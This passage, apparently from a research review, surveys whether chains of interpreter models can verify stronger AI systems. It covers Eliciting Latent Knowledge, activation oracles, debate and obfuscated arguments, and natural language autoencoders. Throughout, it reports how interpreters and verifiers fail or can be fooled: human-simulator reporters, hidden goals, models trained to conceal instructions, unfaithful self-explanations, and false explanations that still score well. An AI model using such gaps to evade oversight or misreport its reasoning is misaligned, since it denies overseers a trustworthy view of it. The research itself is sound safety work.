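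Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They worked out the roles of ten components by hand. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent described eight correctly and none wrongly, and with GPT-5.4 it described six correctly and one wrongly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the benchmark, it described one correctly and seven wrongly. It often mistook components whose output indicates the answer for components that produce it. For example, the output of one late component points strongly towards the correct sum, but removing that component lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent. Ten components are a small sample, but engineers who chose their first interpreter by its description score on the benchmark would have picked the one that did worst on Llama.

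### The diamond in the vault

Better benchmarks could fix much of this, but they consist of questions whose answers people already know, and people want an interpreter for questions whose answers they don't know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why an interpreter that does well on the known questions may not do well on the unknown ones.

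"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. Its prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI looks for actions that lead to footage they like. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera continues to show it on its pedestal. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some way have inferred that the camera will be tampered with, but the people rating the footage see only the diamond.

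An obvious remedy is to ask the model. Developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, so they use simple ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully in harder cases.

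Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator puts the prediction model's conclusions into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and reports that it is in the vault, or in a robber's bag. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage.

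If the diamond is plainly there, the translator and the simulator both answer yes, and if a thief plainly takes it, both answer no. Then a stronger AI tampers with the camera in a way no person would notice. The translator answers no, but the simulator answers yes because a person watching would believe the diamond was safe.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, so they receive the same score. If people mislabel some training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

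An interpreter is a reporter in this sense. An honest interpreter describes what the target model computes, while a human simulator writes what a competent researcher would conclude. In the experiments with published circuits, matching the published answers would not have distinguished the two, because Claude could recite the experts' account and parts of that account were doubtful. The scrambling test suggests that Claude was doing more than reciting, and so was not a pure human simulator.

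### Would harder questions separate them?

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data, and look for a conceivable case in which each would fail.

One approach is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that copies this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized. Engineers who plant a secret in a target model similarly know the truth, while anyone who only examines the model may miss it. But a reporter that instead simulated a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws would pass this test and still fail on an attack that depends on physics no person knows.

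Another option is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues see a gap in this approach even if the assistants are honest and methods such as iterated amplification work. Training a network to make predictions may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that produces explanations. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. With any realistic amount of resources, people and their assistants could then still lack some of the prediction model's knowledge.

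This objection applies to the whole chain. Each accepted interpreter helps people check more than they could before. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people will make fewer mistakes, but it still reports what they would believe.

None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the model already understands, and they say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a translator or a simulator. They look for worst cases because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. Someone who needs only a fairly reliable first interpreter can accept a lower standard, but would still need some reason to think training had produced the translator.

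Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same measurements but have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward the AI for being right about sunshine. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such training would fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that look at how an agent produces its answers.

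*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers whether a model's knowledge of the truth stays readable in its activations while the model plays an untruthful character. If it does, people may not need to rely on what the model tells them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it, when it is used, for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. But people have no ideal evaluator to check whether the model has understood the request.

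People can still test an interpreter's specific claims, such as that an activation represents a fake diamond, by intervening on the target model. But a human simulator's most dangerous answer is that everything looks normal, which gives people no particular activation to change. In the company example, engineers could confirm many of Interpreter 1's specific claims and still not know whether "no hidden goal" meant that the model had none or only that a person would not have found one.

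## Can a weaker model read or judge a stronger one?

At the second link in the company example, Interpreter 1 read the mid-sized models' activations and judged what the stronger Interpreter 2 wrote about them. Judging may be easier, because a weaker model only has to tell a good explanation from a bad one, while reading requires it to make sense of a stronger network's internals.

### Models read themselves best

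*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* examines privileged access, the advantage a model may have in explaining itself rather than another model. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Other researchers had already extracted features from its layers, and the public database Neuronpedia holds a short description of each. The experimenters inserted a feature into an explainer's input as if it were a word, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to reproduce the description. If the explainer's activations had a different format from the target's, they added a linear projection, a grid of weights that converts one format to the other.

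They then tested the explainers on features left out of training, and on two harder cases: whole activations, which mix many features, and differences between pairs of activations. A separate model read each explanation and predicted how strongly pieces of text would trigger the pattern. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and actual strengths, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
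|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (from another company) | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
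| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, but it was much worse at explaining whole activations. Even its better version scored below the method that simply copies a description. It did as well as the target on new features, which resembled its training material. It did worse on unfamiliar material, which is mostly what a verifier would see when inspecting a new model.

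### A difference in coordinates

Some of this gap has little to do with understanding, because two networks can represent the same idea with quite different numbers. With a random projection, the 70B model had to learn the conversion during the explanation training. In the other version, the experimenters first trained the projection on ordinary text, so that the target's converted activations came close to the 70B model's own activations for the same text. This raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which closes 57 percent of the distance to the target's 49.7.

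The remaining 16 points may also come from poor conversion. On one measure of similarity to the target's activations, Llama-3-8B scored 97 percent and the 70B model with its pre-trained projection only 21 percent. But the 70B model may organise its knowledge so differently that no linear projection would be enough, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The experimenters trained the 70B model by adjusting only a small set of added weights, but this probably isn't the reason for its low score, because the target scored 50.6 with the same method.

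The most encouraging result for a chain is that Llama-3-8B read its successor about as well as the successor read itself. The two models have the same architecture and a very similar training history, so developers might be able to keep each new interpreter readable by continuing to train the previous one instead of starting from random weights. However, the two models are close in ability, and it isn't clear that a predecessor could still read a much more capable successor. The similarity that would help a predecessor read its successor may also give both models the same blind spots, which would make the predecessor a less independent check.

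### Has anyone tested a weaker reader?

There appears to be no published experiment in which a clearly weaker model explains a stronger one's activations. In the comparison above, every explainer was at least as large as the target. Later work usually builds the explainer from a copy or close variant of the target. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the chat versions of its targets, which have 8 to 27 billion parameters. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the interpreter and target share all their weights except small add-ons called adapters. Two other papers also use interpreters that began as copies of the target. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an interpreter whether a model believes it is under evaluation, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates interpreters with blind spots for particular concepts.

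*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* has a few side results that come closer to testing whether a weaker model can read a stronger one. Llama-3.1-8B also explained features of Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model from Google. A language model compared the explanations with reference descriptions and gave Llama 34 out of 100, against 43 for Gemma explaining its own features. Copying the nearest description scored 33, so Llama had barely learned to read Gemma. Gemma's chat version scored 57, which suggests that general skill at following instructions can matter more than having exactly the same activations.

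Another test used multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 83 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker explainer overall, predicted Qwen's correctly 58 percent of the time. Being stronger didn't help Qwen much in predicting Llama's answers. It got 57 percent right, while Llama got 64 percent of its own right. The explainers received only text, so this test measures how well they predict behaviour, not how well they read activations.

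A third test did include activations. The experimenters took an activation from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it while the target processed "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict the result. Qwen was right about itself 64 percent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54 percent of the time. But when the experimenters trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still scored 60 percent. Most of Qwen's lead over Llama therefore didn't require reading the activation, and probably came from Qwen being better at predicting how it usually answers.

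### Explanations from the outside

If much of a model's advantage is knowledge of its own habits, an outsider might do reasonably well by studying its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this without using activations. They gave a model a short description of, say, a heart patient, and asked for a diagnosis and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers' measure is

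NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. It gives the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of themselves scored between 11 and 37 percent.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. This lowered the score by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. Self-explanations consistently did better, even when the outside model was stronger, but outside explanations still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. This comparison used only the three best models from each family, so, as before, weak outside models were not tested.

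The gap may be smaller here than in the Llama experiments because the outsiders didn't have to convert another model's activations. A weaker verifier might do better using behaviour rather than internals for questions that behaviour can settle. The method also lets weaker models score a stronger model's explanations. The predictors included GPT-5 mini and several open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and their predictions can be checked against the stronger model's actual answers.

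It is much less useful for finding a hidden goal, which a model may never show in its ordinary behaviour. The models in this study also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, yet between 5 and 15 percent of their explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. It said it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

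### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues call their question-answering interpreters activation oracles. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the target's, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of the target's activation but rescales it to the size the oracle normally handles.

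The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as "talk like a pirate". Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. All the training activations came from the original model, and the researchers then ran tests on fine-tuned versions the oracles had never seen.

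The oracle also identified encoded instructions that some target models followed without revealing them. It succeeded 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Other targets had been fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Given the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on a harmless prompt, the oracle identified the subject of the training about as well as existing methods did.

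So an oracle can read a fine-tuned version of its own base model without further training. This fits the result for Llama-3-8B and supports the idea of building each interpreter from the previous one. But fine-tuning a model to keep a secret doesn't make it much more capable, and a successor in a chain would have to be much more capable than its predecessor.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda had identified earlier. The oracles confabulate, and many of their answers are too vague to be wrong. They can also answer correctly through text inversion, which means reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text as any outside reader could. Such an answer may reveal nothing about the target's reasoning.

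To discourage text inversion, the researchers had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with changes such as using activations from five layers, this raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues still find that the oracles confabulate frequently.

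Asking an oracle the same question several times helps show when it is guessing. On the Taboo task, the improved setup gave the right word 47 percent of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94 percent of the kept answers were right, but only 19 percent of cases had one. A verifier could use such an oracle if most questions can go unanswered.

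Oracles based on Qwen also often answered "No" regardless of the question. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle's answers were right half the time, which is chance. But how strongly it internally favored "Yes" over "No" separated the cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a measure where chance is 0.5. Such an oracle might also answer "No" when asked about a hidden goal, and a verifier that saw only the written answer couldn't tell whether it reflected a real finding.

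### Why checking can be easier than producing

A model that reads activations badly may still be able to judge an explanation, because one clear failure is enough to reject the explanation. Similarly, someone who couldn't have written a program can run it on an input and see that the output is wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared how well models solve problems with how well they check answers, using programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The stronger models solved between 60 and 74 percent of the problems, but were right 76 to 91 percent of the time when they judged whether a given answer was correct. The gap between these figures overstates the advantage of checking, since a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never solves a programming problem.

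The main experiment tested whether a weaker model could judge a stronger one's answers. In consultancy, the basic arrangement, the stronger model gives an answer and argues for it, and the weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Debate adds a critic, another instance of the stronger model, which says whether it agrees with the answer and why. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's score, in percentage points. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything does poorly.

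| Stronger model | Judge | Problems solved alone (stronger model, judge) | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

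Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself but became a much better judge with a critic's help. The improvement for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the judges improved mainly because their approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Wrongful approval is the error a chain most needs to avoid. Rejecting a good interpreter only causes delay, but a bad one that gets approved becomes the next verifier.

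In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked answers less often when they had a critic. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B verified the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16 to 31 percent and mostly summarised what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

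Earlier debate experiments gave mixed results, with debate helping most when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge and less when the judge could already see everything. In some of these experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors in such consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues let each model argue for the answer it judged correct, so their results concern honest mistakes more than deception.

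Applying this to interpreters raises two difficulties. In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's, so the weaker model was mostly relying on the stronger one's judgement. At the second link of a chain, the obvious critic would be another copy of Interpreter 2, which nobody has accepted yet. The judges could also see the whole problem and the proposed answer, whereas a judge of an interpreter's explanation may be unable to read the activation being explained and would then have to rely on interventions.

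### Flaws that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for problems too large for the judge to check in full. One AI splits its answer into smaller claims, the opponent attacks one of them, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

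Splitting the argument is necessary because a version that people can check may be far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can happen even when the AI's own computation is short. Debaters therefore explore only one path through the argument, and the method works only if the honest side can find the false claim.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported a serious problem from debates between people. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater has to choose a step for the judge to inspect, and 99 times out of 100 that step will be sound. The judge can't simply believe a debater who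 says there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument.

This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats it as the main way a debate could give the wrong result. Writing out the whole debate would expose the flaw, but the debaters don't have enough computing power to do so.

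An interpreter could produce such an argument without intending to deceive. Interpreter 2 might support "this model has no hidden goal" with thousands of small claims about features, one of which is false. Interpreter 1 could check any one of these claims but would be unlikely to choose the false one. A second copy of Interpreter 2, acting as critic, might be no better at finding it.

### Replies from debate theory

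One reply, from 2024, is to have the debater write out the complete argument in a form people can judge, instead of splitting it. An honest debater can then always win with a reasonable amount of computation. But this gives up the main benefit of debate, since the software engineer in the example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

Prover-estimator debate still has one AI, the prover, split its argument into claims, but it changes who has to find the flaw. The other AI, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden an error so well that neither AI can find it, the estimator can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

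Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is unstable. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance. An argument based on a program passing many tests is more stable, because the conclusion can survive doubts about a few tests.

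The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the only available arguments for it are unstable. This is the safer error, but it makes the method less useful. The proof is also fairly new, and an earlier version had a mistake in its main theorem caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the mistake.

The stability condition would probably count against an interpreter's finding of "no hidden goal", because that finding may depend on ruling out a very large number of possible mechanisms, with a little doubt about each. A debate under these rules might therefore reject Interpreter 3's report even if it were true.

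The theorems also assume that the judge correctly answers the small questions at the end of a debate. In a chain of interpreters, many of those questions would be about single activations in a stronger model. Weaker models have little track record of reading such activations, so the judge would need to answer these questions by experiment.

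## Can a false explanation pass the check?

Experiments on a stronger model's activations take time, and a chain would need many of them, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate for every explanation. The usual idea is that if someone who sees only the explanation can predict what the network did, the explanation must contain some information about it. A link in the chain could then run without people, provided that false explanations score badly.

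### Predicting a neuron from its description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. A neuron is a unit that produces a number, its activity, for each word or word fragment. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then used the description to guess the neuron's activity on a text, giving each word a whole number from 0 to 10 (InfoQ, 2023). The description's score measures how well these guesses match the real activity, a method called simulation scoring.

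OpenAI's summary under the same title reports scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. More capable explainers did better, but GPT-4 still did worse than people, and the method worked less well when the models being explained were larger.

Even a high score meant only that the description predicted when the neuron was active. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the network capitalize the next word, or it might help it count sentences. The description "responds to full stops" would score well either way, even though it doesn't explain what the neuron does for the network.

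Simulation scoring is also lenient towards descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "responds to 'stop'" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it isn't. This leniency was one reason to develop newer scores. In detection, a model uses the description to identify passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate it.

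In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compared four of these scores, including simulation, and found that the results depend too much on details of the scoring procedure to be a stable measure of the features. More worryingly, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores hardly distinguished features of trained networks from features of networks with random weights. A description can apparently predict activity well even where there is no learned computation to explain.

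### From an activation to words and back

The interpreter that read Claude Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" is one half of a natural language autoencoder. This method uses a similar backwards test, but on whole activations, and also trains the interpreter on the result.

The first half, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder symbol, which the researchers replace with the activation, and it writes an explanation. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

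loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over many activations, all rescaled to the same length. The reconstruction score, which researchers call the fraction of variance explained, compares this loss with a very simple guess:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

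An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training on the Claude Opus 4.5 summaries described earlier, a stage they call the warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next word. One text about a purge at the Korean court breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 replies, among other things, that the dynasty's name, Joseon, needs completing and that the style is a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from summaries. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to Opus 4.5 are leading. After the warm start, the score is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

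The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor turns each into an activation, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write explanations like those that led to close reconstructions. The reconstructor also learns from the same explanations. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm-start style. The interpreters in the study reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

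Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses accurate reconstruction as a substitute test because nobody can check the explanations directly. This makes the method attractive for a chain, since the reconstruction score needs no answer key or competent judge, and developers could calculate it for a model that no person understands.

### What the score leaves out

The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the score went up.

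Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their finished interpreters were hiding information in the wording. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the points and translated the text into French, then measured the score again. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting explanations to remove contradictions, or shortening them to two or three sentences, lowered the score much more, but these changes also remove content, so a lower score is expected. The explanations seem to convey information mostly through their ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code. These tests don't rule out false explanations, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

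The interpreter's claims about the theme of a text were right more often than its claims about names or details. For the Korean text, for example, it named a specific historical source that does concern Korean history but that the passage never mentioned. Claims that came up at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while the score rose.

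The reconstructor might still help to find false claims, because deleting a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should do little harm to the reconstruction. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing a true claim did more damage than removing a false one. However, removing false claims related to the topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones, and the results for single explanations were noisy. They conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak verifier of individual claims. A verifier in a chain needs to judge individual claims, because one false claim about a goal could matter more than many true claims about style.

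Dingeto tried changing claims instead of deleting them, using a released interpreter for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when he replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, only about 2 percent of the replacements made a detectable difference. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. A related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Masking the content words, however, ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that most of the score comes from the general subject. In many cases, the activation probably doesn't contain the details and the interpreter makes them up.

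### Starting from false summaries

If the score tolerates false details, errors in the warm start may survive the later training. A July 2026 robustness study, cited in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026), tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The study used Anthropic's released code and changed only the text Claude wrote for the warm start.

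First they added one sentence to every summary, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose a sentence very unlikely to reflect Qwen's thinking, so an interpreter that repeated it would be presenting Claude's text as Qwen's thought. After the warm start, the interpreter added the sentence to every explanation. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds.

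They then made the sentiment harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. One summary compared the structure of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 rounds, 9 percent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6 percent did. At the end, there were two mentions in 1,000 explanations, one of them about Carthage College, and neither was admiring.

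The experimenters attribute both results to the length limit. An explanation could have at most 150 tokens (words or word fragments), and praise for Carthage uses up tokens without helping to rebuild the activation. This is encouraging for a chain, because an earlier model's irrelevant habits won't necessarily pass to its successor.

The third experiment went much worse. Claude had to write summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. It also said that the last word, "wheat", belonged to a list of seven grains and that "barley" would come next. "Wheat" was the correct last word, and Claude nearly always identified the last word correctly despite the instructions.

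The experimenters ran both trained interpreters, the normal one and the one that had started from false summaries, on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and rated each against the text, giving partial credit and skipping any it couldn't rate. In this study, "plausible" means true of the text, not merely convincing.

| Warm start | Score after warm start | Final score | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
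|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The interpreter that started from false summaries eventually scored almost as well as the normal interpreter, but 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made it very slightly more truthful. The normal interpreter became less truthful as its score improved, losing almost two-thirds of its plausible claims.

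One test text describes leg exercises and breaks off partway through the word "exercise", at "exer". The normal interpreter described it as marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, which is partly right, but added that the equipment was for elderly and disabled people, which is not in the text. The other interpreter described the text as being about a book. Both detected the fragment "exer".

### Why the score stayed high

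The experimenters offer two possible reasons. The first is that a few true details are enough. The final paragraph of an explanation usually quotes the last word of the text, and that word was correct even in the false summaries. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely matters. In a quick side experiment, an interpreter trained only on the final paragraphs of the normal summaries reached 0.67. If this is the main reason, most of each explanation can be false without lowering the score much.

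The second explanation is that the false claims are informative because they are false in a regular way. If you know that someone always swaps the words "cat" and "dog", you can still learn from them which animal is in the room. Claude's false statements depended on the text, so the reconstructor could learn which falsehood went with which kind of text. In a related effect called subliminal learning, a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

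Both explanations may be right, but they have different consequences for anyone trying to fix the score. Explanations could in principle become shorter and lose their padding, but a regular falsehood helps the reconstructor, so training would tend to preserve it.

Dingeto found direct evidence of such regular falsehoods in a simpler setting. He trained small autoencoders on stories and market scenes built from templates, so he knew every fact each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. For example, a pair might use "red" to mean a blue hat. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of this wording that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The paraphrasing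 tests on Anthropic's interpreters could have missed such a code, because a translation of "red" still means red.

The robustness study has important limits. It used one small, fairly old model, relied on a language model for all the rating, and used 20,000 documents where Anthropic's configuration used 100,000. The experimenters attribute the normal interpreter's lower reconstruction score, 0.70 compared with Anthropic's 0.75, to the smaller dataset. The interpreter for Claude Opus 4.6 makes plausible claims much more often. About 64 percent of its claims about themes are plausible, as are 28 percent of those about named people or things and 24 percent of those about details. But its reconstruction score is only 0.61. Scores for different target models are hard to compare, but ranking these interpreters by score would put the more truthful one last.

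### More useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and also found that explanations got worse as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of claims the text didn't support with the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, into an index that correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Both quantities change steadily over a training run, so the correlations can't show that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude, and the difference may come from the models or from how the two teams counted. With a normal warm start, none of the three teams saw claims become more truthful as the score rose.

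The explanations nevertheless became more useful. A judging model that saw only an explanation had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates, or answer questions about the text's topic, language or tense. It also had to tell apart pairs of very similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and it got better at this during training.

One text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The interpreter's explanation correctly describes the text as giving somebody's real name, but the three names it offers are all invented. The explanation would help a reader guess the text's subject but would mislead them about the name. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without using words. On artificial data with known features, they explained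 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features.

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to commit to a single guess. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and an explanation correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so the best single guess is no better than before and the explanation earns no reward. With activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected loss for an explanation *z* is

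2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to *z*. Any information that leaves this average unchanged goes unrewarded.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and the explanation, and rewards explanations that help remove the blur. For example, if the blurred copy could be pointing either right or up, the word "horizontal" shows that the direction is right. The table compares Anthropic's released interpreters with the team's own versions.

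| Target model | Method | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard method, repeated | 83.7% | 97.6% |
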